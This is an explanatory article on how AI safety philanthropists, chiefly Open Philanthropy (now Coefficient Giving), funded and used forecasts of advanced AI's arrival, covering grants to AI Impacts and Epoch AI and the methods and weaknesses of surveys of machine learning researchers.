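# AI timeline forecasts as an input to safety grantmaking

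## Why would a funder of AI safety pay for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Philanthropists have financed much of it since 2015, when the field was tiny. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), two of the field's main institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each ran on about $1 million a year. Some of the same philanthropists have also paid for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, because the date affects how a funder should spend and they did not trust the existing forecasts.

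The largest of these funders is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 to signal that it now advises many donors. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but for most of its history its employees worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). By the time it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes. It published the forecasts and made the grants of its first decade under the old name.

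Three smaller funders also matter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, ran one of the first grant rounds for AI safety research in 2015 with a donation from Elon Musk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, until the fund's team resigned and the exchange filed for bankruptcy.

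### Medians and early tails

People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over when a defined level of AI will arrive. Its median is the year by which the forecaster gives arrival a 50% chance. Its early tail is the probability of arrival well before the median, for example within the next 15 years. Most people quote only the median, which omits much of what a funder needs.

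Suppose two forecasters in 2020 both give 2050 as their median date for the arrival of advanced AI. Ana thinks a breakthrough could come at any time, with the same chance every year. A 50% chance of arrival within 30 years implies a chance of about 2.3% a year, which gives a 29% chance by 2035. Ben thinks advanced AI requires computing power that will become affordable around 2050. His forecast is a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, which gives a 7% chance by 2035.

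| Arrival by | Ana (constant yearly chance) | Ben (bell curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 21% | 2% |
| 2035 | 29% | 7% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2065 | 65% | 93% |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of four in the probability that advanced AI will arrive in the next 15 years, but a funder who heard only "2050" from both would think they agree.

Funders have held timelines with late medians but a substantial chance of early arrival. Nick Beckstead, then at the FTX Future Fund, gave a 20% chance of advanced AI by 2043 and 60% by 2100. He described a distribution that slopes gently downward, with about twice as much weight on the present as on the end of the century. Taken literally, that shape has its median around 2080. AI was still one of the fund's top priorities. Open Philanthropy's best-known early forecast, at least a 10% chance within 20 years of 2016, also concerned the early tail and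 gave no median.

### What is supposed to arrive

A timeline is also only as clear as the event it dates, and forecasters have used at least three terms for the event. Open Philanthropy's own is transformative AI, or TAI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, added a more detailed test that AI could pass in any of three ways:

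- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of human workers.
- It could itself be the driving technology, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy analyst who wrote its most influential forecast, later put a number on how much AI would have to speed up economic growth to count as transformative, in a passage included in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a 2025 discussion on the web forum LessWrong. Growth in world output sped up about tenfold over the Industrial Revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year to 1%. Cotra would call software transformative if it caused a second tenfold acceleration, from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%, assuming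 people used it wherever it would be profitable. Most people have a far smaller change in mind when they call a technology transformative, so Open Philanthropy published a separate note to prevent confusion.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what software can do, regardless of its economic effect. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy analyst Tom Davidson defined it as software that matches any human at virtually every cognitive task and costs no more than paying a person to do it. Karnofsky meant transformative AI (TAI) to be the looser term. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology enough to be transformative while remaining poor at much else, so TAI could arrive before AGI, perhaps by many years. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019)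 likewise says that the older terms focus concern mostly on systems that are human-like or very general.

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used a third term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined HLMI as arriving when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median of the combined answers was 2047. Other respondents in the same survey were asked about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of some 70 years. Part of it may come from the wording. A funder who compares medians from different sources without checking the definitions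 can be off by decades.

The term "AGI" can cover several events. Beckstead used it for a world in which, for any human job, some program could do the work for $25 an hour or less. His definition also included any AI that transformed the world as profoundly, which brings it close to transformative AI (TAI). *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), which invited essays on the same question, described AGI as AI that can be trained to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks. Schukraft and Favaloro also accepted essays about TAI because they cared about the danger.

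### Three decisions that depend on the date

A forecast is worth paying for only if it could change what the buyer does. For a funder of AI safety, the arrival date first affects how much money should go to AI rather than to malaria nets, farm animals or pandemic preparedness. If transformative AI is a century away, later donors can do most of the safety work, and they will know far more about the systems involved.

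Beckstead was unusually explicit about how large a change in forecast would matter to the Future Fund. The fund offered large prizes for arguments that moved its probabilities past stated thresholds, because a change of mind could redirect "hundreds of millions of dollars". It put the probability of AGI by 2043 at 20%, and the thresholds were 10% and 45%. It put the probability of AGI by 2100 at 60%, and offered a prize for lowering that to 30% but none for raising it. The fund evidently thought that more confidence in AGI arriving some time this century would change little, while more confidence in it arriving within 20 years would change a lot.

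The date also affects how fast to spend. Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes, and money they have not yet given can earn investment returns. But a grant to prevent a catastrophe is worthless once the catastrophe has happened, and it may do little good once the critical systems are running. A funder who waits from 2020 to 2030 has a 2% chance of waiting too long on Ben's timeline and a 21% chance on Ana's. Few investments would make up for Ana's 21% risk. Open Philanthropy faced a version of this choice in 2018, when it had to decide whether to expand its other programmes or keep money back for later work on the long-term future. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that it had chosen for the time being to keep more in reserve while it sought more confidence about its priorities.

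Forecasts also help a funder decide what kind of work to pay for. A doctoral fellowship takes about five years to produce a researcher, and a new institute may need ten before governments listen to it. Testing an existing model for dangerous abilities can give results in months. The sooner a funder expects advanced AI, the stronger the case for quick work, though a mix makes sense for anyone as unsure as Ana.

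Open Philanthropy's early AI safety grants mostly funded work that would take years to produce results. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe grants for academic research, new institutions and "talent pipelines". The largest AI grant in the 2018 review was a five-year commitment to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Berger and Oehlsen explain that the foundation chose such grants because nobody knew which interventions would help, or even whether tighter regulation would lower the risk or raise it. A funder with that uncertainty might well pay for training and basic research whenever it expected advanced AI to arrive, so these grants don't show that Open Philanthropy expected it to come late.

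### Worldview diversification

Most foundations have a donor who has already picked a cause, so they do not need to compare AI with malaria. Open Philanthropy set out to find the causes where money would do the most good, and it soon met disagreements that evidence could not settle. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, about facts, moral values and how to handle uncertainty, that favour a certain kind of giving. The foundation's policy, worldview diversification, was to put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

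Diminishing returns are one reason to spread money across worldviews. Karnofsky guessed that in a field such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, once the best opportunities have funding, ten times as much money accomplishes only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum achieves 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending ten times that sum on the best worldview alone achieves 10 units, while dividing it equally among all ten achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky conceded that the argument holds only while the worldviews are of roughly similar value. If one is better by orders of magnitude, funding it alone does more good despite diminishing returns.

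By the time of the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Open Philanthropy had divided its giving into three parts. The longtermist part served the view that most of what matters morally lies in the far future, so preventing human extinction comes first. The other two served people alive now and animals alive now. Cotra explained that a foundation could divide its money according to how plausible it finds each view, or it could multiply each view's plausibility by the amount at stake. Under the second method, most reasonable calculations would give all the money to the longtermist part.

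Diversification thus required the foundation to divide its money without a formula for doing so. Research could not settle the moral questions, but it could reduce uncertainty about some of the factual ones. The date of transformative AI was among the most important of these, since the case for immediate heavy spending on AI risk relied on a fair chance of early arrival. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* called this research "crucial" both for dividing capital between long-term and near-term giving and for choosing among long-term causes.

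### Worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy called the research "worldview investigations" and made it a major task for the analysts it had hired in 2018. They were to identify debatable beliefs that influenced its choice of causes, examine the arguments on both sides, and write up the results. Karnofsky's example was the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He had based it largely on undocumented conversations, many of them with three friends who worked in AI, after finding that experts answered surveys off the cuff and that extrapolating trends was little help. Outsiders could not check this reasoning, but a public report would let critics challenge it. Karnofsky wrote that a change of mind on either side would be a major benefit.

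The work went slowly. Each question spanned several academic fields and didn't fit the methods of any, so an analyst had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in one. The team had planned to study various questions about AI risk, but within a year it had dropped all of them except when advanced AI would arrive. Cotra had expected to write a fairly simple evaluation of the technical advisers' arguments, but complications kept appearing, and she had no academic convention for deciding when such a report was finished. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion who had watched the team recalled that investigations generally took more than a year and ended with a long review by outside experts before publication.

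Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, could list the first results, and more followed:

- Joe Carlsmith (2020) used four methods to estimate how much computing power would match a human brain.
- Cotra (2020), in the draft report known as "biological anchors", estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and when someone could afford it.
- David Roodman (2020) modelled the past and future growth of the world economy.
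- Davidson (2021), in "semi-informative priors", set aside the technical details of AI and reasoned from the record of other ambitious research efforts.
- Davidson (2021) also examined whether AI could raise economic growth about tenfold by 2100.
- Carlsmith (2021) turned from dates to dangers, in a draft report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe.
- Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

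The analysts published their reports under their own names, and Open Philanthropy stated in a 2024 guide to them that it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagreed. But Beckstead, who had led the worldview investigations when they began, cited Carlsmith, Davidson and Cotra in support of the odds that the Future Fund published in 2022. The timelines of two of the field's big funders were therefore based partly on the same few reports.

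## Who paid for timeline research, and how much?

Open Philanthropy made its first outside grant for research on AI timelines in December 2016, giving $32,000 to AI Impacts, a project in Berkeley, California. In October 2026 the foundation, by then called Coefficient Giving, gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress. It has given the two groups about $49 million in total, nearly all of it since 2022.

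The table below lists the grants to AI Impacts and Epoch, and one to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for related work. The AI Impacts amounts come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants, the Epoch amounts from Epoch AI's *Our funding*, and the MIT amount from Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | General support |
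| June 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | General support, two years |
| November 2020 | AI Impacts | $50,000 | General support |
| November 2020 | MIT | $550,688 | Neil Thompson's research on trends in AI and computing |
| June 2022 | AI Impacts | $364,893 | General support |
| June 2022 | Epoch AI | $1,960,000 | General support |
| Between June 2022 and March 2024 | AI Impacts | $345,000 | Survey of AI researchers |
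| February 2023 | Epoch AI | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | Epoch AI | $6,922,565 | General support |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | $620,000 | General support, two years |
| April 2024 or February 2025 | Epoch AI | $4,132,488 | General support, two years |
| March 2025 | Epoch AI | $70,000 | Improvements to a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI | $8,500,000 | General support |
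| March 2026 | Epoch AI | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | Epoch AI | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | $22,732,096 | General support |

Epoch dates the $4,132,488 grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives an award date of February 2025.

### AI Impacts

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014, and Grace later ran the surveys of AI researchers. The project has operated within the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received some of the grants on its behalf.

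The founders of AI Impacts thought that public discussion of advanced AI was fragmented and not very credible. They planned to write a page on each important question, set out the evidence, and keep revising it in response to disagreement. The questions included when human-level AI would arrive, how much warning there would be, and whether such systems would tend to pursue particular goals. AI Impacts lists philanthropists among its intended readers, along with researchers and policymakers.

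AI Impacts is best known for its surveys, but much of its early work was historical. One long project looked for discontinuities, meaning events that suddenly advanced a technology by at least ten years of progress at its earlier rate. The atomic bomb was one, measured by energy released per kilogram of explosive. If such jumps are common, forecasters who extrapolate trends should allow a larger chance that AI will arrive early.

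Other pages tracked the falling price of computing hardware and the gains from better algorithms on the same hardware. A forecast like Cotra's needs estimates of both.

AI Impacts later covered a wider range of topics. In 2023 and 2024 its blog published a study of scientists who had considered whether their research might end the world, a history of how environmentalism became partisan in the United States, and a list of ten arguments that AI threatens human existence. Grace and Nathan Young also tested how about 500 people responded to an argument that AI is risky. Little of this work was about timelines, so even the grants to AI Impacts paid only partly for timeline research.

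Open Philanthropy was at first a minor backer of AI Impacts, giving it $182,000 in three grants up to 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $450,000 by July 2022, according to the entry *AI Impacts* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The FTX Future Fund had given $250,000, and Longterm Wiki lists a grant of that size from June 2022 for repeating the 2016 survey. The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes money from many donors, gave $75,000, according to EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020).

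The Future of Life Institute included AI Impacts in its 2015 grant round. AI Impacts acknowledges the institute's support without giving an amount, and also thanks the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Effective Altruism and the company Fathom Computing. Longterm Wiki lists eight grants from donors other than Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2023, totaling about $1.57 million. Open Philanthropy's six grants total $1,511,893, roughly half of the money for which there are figures.

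Open Philanthropy names Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra as the "grant investigators" for the November 2020 grant, the staff members responsible for assessing the proposal. Cotra had just circulated the draft of her biological anchors report, and Davidson would publish his report on semi-informative priors a few months later. The foundation's in-house forecasters were therefore also deciding whether to recommend funding an outside group that worked on the same question. Daniel Dewey, another staff member, had investigated the 2018 grant.

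AI Impacts is now much smaller than it was in October 2023, when it had four full-time staff: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. By late November 2026 all four were past contributors, and Grace was the only researcher, with two people in support roles. The blog had no posts for more than ten months, from December 2024 to October 2025. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant of $620,000 was for two years, so it would have run out in about 2025. AI Impacts still runs surveys, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of a 2024 round.

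### Epoch AI

Open Philanthropy's first grant to Epoch, in June 2022, was larger than everything it has given AI Impacts. Eight more followed, for a total of $47.8 million by October 2026. The $188,558 grant of February 2023 was for "worldview investigations" related to AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations*. By then Open Philanthropy was paying outsiders to do some of the same work its own analysts did.

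Most of Epoch's work is measurement. Its staff use satellite images and building permits to track the construction of data centres, keep databases of AI models and chips, and combine dozens of tests into a single index of how capable models are. Epoch also does some forecasting. In 2025 it published an economic model of automation, and a report for Google DeepMind on whether the growth of AI training could continue to 2030. For the report, Epoch examined possible shortages of computing power, electricity and data, and found that developers could probably overcome each of them.

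The full $47.8 million therefore shouldn't be counted as spending on timelines, but timeline forecasts do use measurements of this kind. In a user survey published by Epoch AI (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, called timelines a "key crux" for its AI strategy, meaning a question whose answer could change the strategy. He added that his colleagues were working on an updated timelines analysis and often took their parameter values from Epoch's reports. A testimonial in a grantee's annual report will be favourable, but this one describes a specific use.

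Epoch depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of the money in Epoch's list of donations of $70,000 or more. Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in two grants in 2026. Epoch also sells research to clients, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government. It got its own board when it became an independent nonprofit in early 2025, and Davidson and Cotra were two of the board's four members in January 2026.

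The October 2026 grant of $22.7 million is hard to compare with the earlier ones. Epoch spent about $5 million in 2025, when it had 21 full-time staff, so the grant must be meant either to last several years or to pay for a large expansion.

### Forecasting as a cause of its own

Open Philanthropy had funded work on forecasting in general since 2015, including research by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments showed that some people are reliably better forecasters than others. It later made forecasting a separate cause with its own budget, in 2023 according to an earlier version of its page on the subject and in 2024 according to a later version.

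Most of the work in this area aimed to improve forecasting and get officials and other decision-makers to use it, and had little to do with AI timelines. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the forecasting website Metaculus $11.9 million in five grants, all but about $630,000 of it to develop the platform. In May 2025, FutureSearch received a $356,000 grant to automate the writing of forecasting questions.

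Coefficient Giving no longer treats forecasting as an area of its own. Its *Request for Proposals* had invited applications by February 6, 2026 for AI tools that make forecasts or support sound reasoning, and Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on them. On February 25 it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund has been inactive since March 30. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

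The closure of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund hurt general forecasting groups more than it hurt timeline research. Epoch received its largest grant nearly seven months after the fund closed. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which built tools for making estimates, is among the general groups that have wound down. In the online discussion *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a QURI member recalled that the FTX Future Fund and then the Forecasting Fund had taken an interest in such work, and that "both closed fairly quickly". Most of the remaining funders, they wrote, had turned to fields such as technical AI safety and biological risk.

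### The share of AI safety money

The best figures for a comparison cover 2024 and 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its grants for technical AI safety at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, or $203 million in total. Epoch received $12.7 million over the same period, equal to about 6% of that total, whichever date is right for the disputed grant. Coefficient Giving also pays for AI policy work and training people to enter the field, so Epoch's share of the funder's total AI safety giving was smaller. Adding the tournaments and forecasting platforms would raise the percentage, but most of that money was for questions other than when advanced AI would arrive.

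The share may have risen in 2026. Epoch's grants this year total $26.1 million, which would be about 17% of technical safety giving if such giving stayed at its 2025 level. Spreading the October grant over several years would lower the percentage.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $2,652,500 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. This was more than all six of its grants to AI Impacts combined, and nearly 15 times what AI Impacts had received from Open Philanthropy by the end of 2020.

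Grace (2022), written when AI Impacts was hiring in March 2022, argued that understanding the situation was worth more at the margin than additional work on technical safety or governance. For instance, if researchers could show that the risk from AI was not severe, people could turn to other important problems. Grace had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but Open Philanthropy gave the same argument for its worldview investigations.

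A funder that cares about timelines may still spend only a small share of its budget on forecasting them, because the research needs just a few salaries and some data. Experiments on AI models need expensive computing, and a training programme must support many people at once. A funder could spend 2% of its budget on forecasts and use them to decide how to spend the rest.

The grant lists also leave out the foundation's own analysts, whose salaries were an operating cost. Until 2022 their time was probably the largest expense in timeline research. Five of their six reports from 2020 and 2021 bear on when transformative AI might arrive. If each took one person a year, at an annual cost of $200,000 including overheads, the five reports cost $1 million. Both the time and the annual cost are guesses, and the time is probably too low, since investigations generally took longer. The grants in the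 table up to the end of 2021 total about $730,000, most of it for MIT.

Since then the balance has shifted to outside groups, first because Epoch's grants grew so large and then because the analysts Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith left in 2025. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the March 2026 letter that research organisations elsewhere could now be a good place for such work. But he also felt a growing need for researchers on staff who could turn it into plans for grants, and named rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for the year.

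## What have surveys of machine learning researchers found, and how far can they be trusted?

The newest surveys of people who work on AI date from the autumn of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Neither result gives a funder much of a timeline, because researchers who want a slowdown may disagree about dates, and the staff of one company are not a representative sample of the field.

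The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is still the main source of researchers' own timeline forecasts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, making it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, and anyone can download its anonymised answers.

### Results from 2012 to 2023

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll that asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

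For her first survey, published as "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", Grace and her co-authors wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The 2022 round repeated almost all the questions word for word, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It went to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, and 17% of them took part. In 2023 the team added four more conferences and journals and wrote to every author whose address it could find, and 15% responded.

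The HLMI question hardly changed over the three rounds. Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is the point, such as serving on a jury, to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A separate group answered the question about full automation of labor, which concerns occupations instead of tasks.

| Round | Answers on HLMI | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation by |
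|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates come from Grace and colleagues, and the numbers of answers for 2016 and 2022 come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). There are fewer answers than respondents because each person received only a random selection of the questions.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, and 524 (about 20%) took part. The respondents' median forecast was 2060 for machines that can do almost everything people can do now. Zhang's team had reworded many of Grace's questions, so the result isn't directly comparable, but it fits with a median that hardly moved for six years.

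The median then fell by 13 years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which ChatGPT launched. The wider pool of respondents does not explain the drop, since people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else. The new median was back within the range that Müller and Bostrom's experts had given a decade earlier.

The early tail of the forecasts moved less in calendar years than the median did. Respondents in 2022 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, and respondents in 2023 gave it a 10% chance by 2027. Measured from the year of each survey, that horizon shrank from seven years to four. A funder who read only the medians would have seen forecasts decades away and missed the 10% chance of HLMI within four years.

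No later survey of this size had replaced the 2023 median by early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that in June 2026 a separate expert panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI that can do most non-physical work.

### From three answers to a curve

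Nobody who takes the survey draws a probability distribution. Each respondent types in three pairs of numbers, and the researchers build the curve afterwards.

Half the respondents get the "fixed-probabilities" version, which asks how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the "fixed-years" version, which asks for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions use 50 years as the last date. The 40 was a mistake in the first survey, and the team kept it so that the rounds would match.)

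Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions start at zero and can have a long right tail. The density at *t* years is proportional to *t*<sup>*k*−1</sup>*e*<sup>−*t*/*θ*</sup>, where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. Suppose a respondent gives the median answers to the 2023 fixed-probabilities version, which were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years.

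Other answers fit worse, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every set of three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers examined. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast barely changed, so the poor fits do it little harm.

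In the next step, which matters more, Grace and colleagues calculate the mean of everyone's probability that HLMI will have arrived by each future year. If three researchers give 2%, 10% and 78% for the same year, the mean is 30%, although two of the three think arrival by then is unlikely. The median is 10%. A minority who expect HLMI soon can therefore raise the early part of the mean curve a good deal, and a minority who doubt it will ever arrive can lower the late part.

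Adamczewski calculated that the mean curve for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. The curve for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Some respondents had answered "never", which the team entered as 100 million years.

Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was better. A funder has a good case for using the mean. If any of the respondents might be right and the funder cannot tell which, the average of their probabilities is a reasonable probability to act on, while the median would discard the estimates of the minority who expect early arrival. The mean still doesn't show how divided the respondents are, since it would also be 30% if they all answered 30%.

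### The effect of wording

Respondents are randomly assigned to one of two versions of the HLMI question, so both versions should produce the same curve. In 2023, the fitted curve reached 50% after 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group, who were given probabilities and asked for dates, and after 34 years for the fixed-years group, who were given dates and asked for probabilities. The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. The median fixed-probabilities answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, while the median fixed-years answer was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40.

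That difference is larger than the 13-year fall that made the 2023 survey newsworthy, but it doesn't explain the fall, since every round used both versions. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect.

| Question in 2023 | Years to an even chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
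| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
| HLMI, fixed years | 34 | 2057 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 24 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, both versions combined | 93 | 2116 |
| Extrapolation from progress in the respondent's own area | 19 | 2042 |

The combined forecasts give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation less than a 20% chance, even though the two should arrive at about the same time because jobs consist of tasks. The medians were more than sixty years apart in all three rounds, so one unusual sample can't explain the gap.

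The survey told both groups to consider only what would be feasible, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is wrong to attribute the later date for full automation to a requirement that businesses actually deploy the technology. Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Also, the people asked about full automation first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

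The last row of the table comes from a more indirect question. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the direct answers on HLMI. Two of the three approaches therefore give dates in the 2040s, but that is weak support for the earlier date, because progress in separate areas might not produce a machine that can do everything.

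Adamczewski treated the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers with equal weight. Using medians, this gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A funder could therefore use the same survey to put the 20% date at either 2031 or 2048. The earlier date would justify hurrying, while the later one would leave time to train a generation of researchers.

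Most readers see only the earlier forecast, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Who answered

About 85% of the researchers Grace and colleagues reached in 2023 did not take part, and the results would mislead if those people held different views. The team tried to keep opinions from affecting who responded by describing the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, and by offering participants $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. They adopted the payment after a trial in which people offered money responded at a substantially higher rate.

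It also compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Most of these characteristics had no significant connection with HLMI forecasts, but people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and were somewhat less likely to respond. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date, as Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the survey.

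These checks are reassuring about broad groups, but they would not reveal a difference confined to the few companies that build the most advanced models, because their employees are a small part of "industry". The Anthropic survey suggests that those employees may expect much faster progress, whether because they know more or because they have a stake in it.

People with strong views about AI risk may also have been keener to take part, while sceptics may have given up when they saw the questions. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey, so few can have left in annoyance. The 2022 round is harder to defend on this point, since only 73% finished. Grace and colleagues also asked how much thought people had given to when HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% answered "a great deal", so enthusiasts were evidently a small minority of the sample.

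Critics have also asked whether the survey's funders influenced it. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the team thanks Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith, Nick Beckstead, Alexander Berger and Jaan Tallinn in the acknowledgments for their help. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money went on payments meant to reduce bias. The repeated wording is better evidence against such influence, because the team could not easily tailor questions it had fixed in 2016.

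### Skill at forecasting

The 7.6% figure is less reassuring about respondents' expertise. Most know machine learning well but had given little thought to when HLMI would arrive before taking the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes. Grace and colleagues concede that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own subjects. They also found no significant difference in HLMI forecasts by length of career or number of citations.

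One defence of these surveys is that the average of many poor guesses can be accurate if people err in different directions, because their errors then cancel. Averaging cannot remove an error that most people share, and the framing effects show that the survey has errors of this kind. A change of wording moved the fixed-years group as a whole toward later dates, and even a sample ten times as large would not have reduced that shift.

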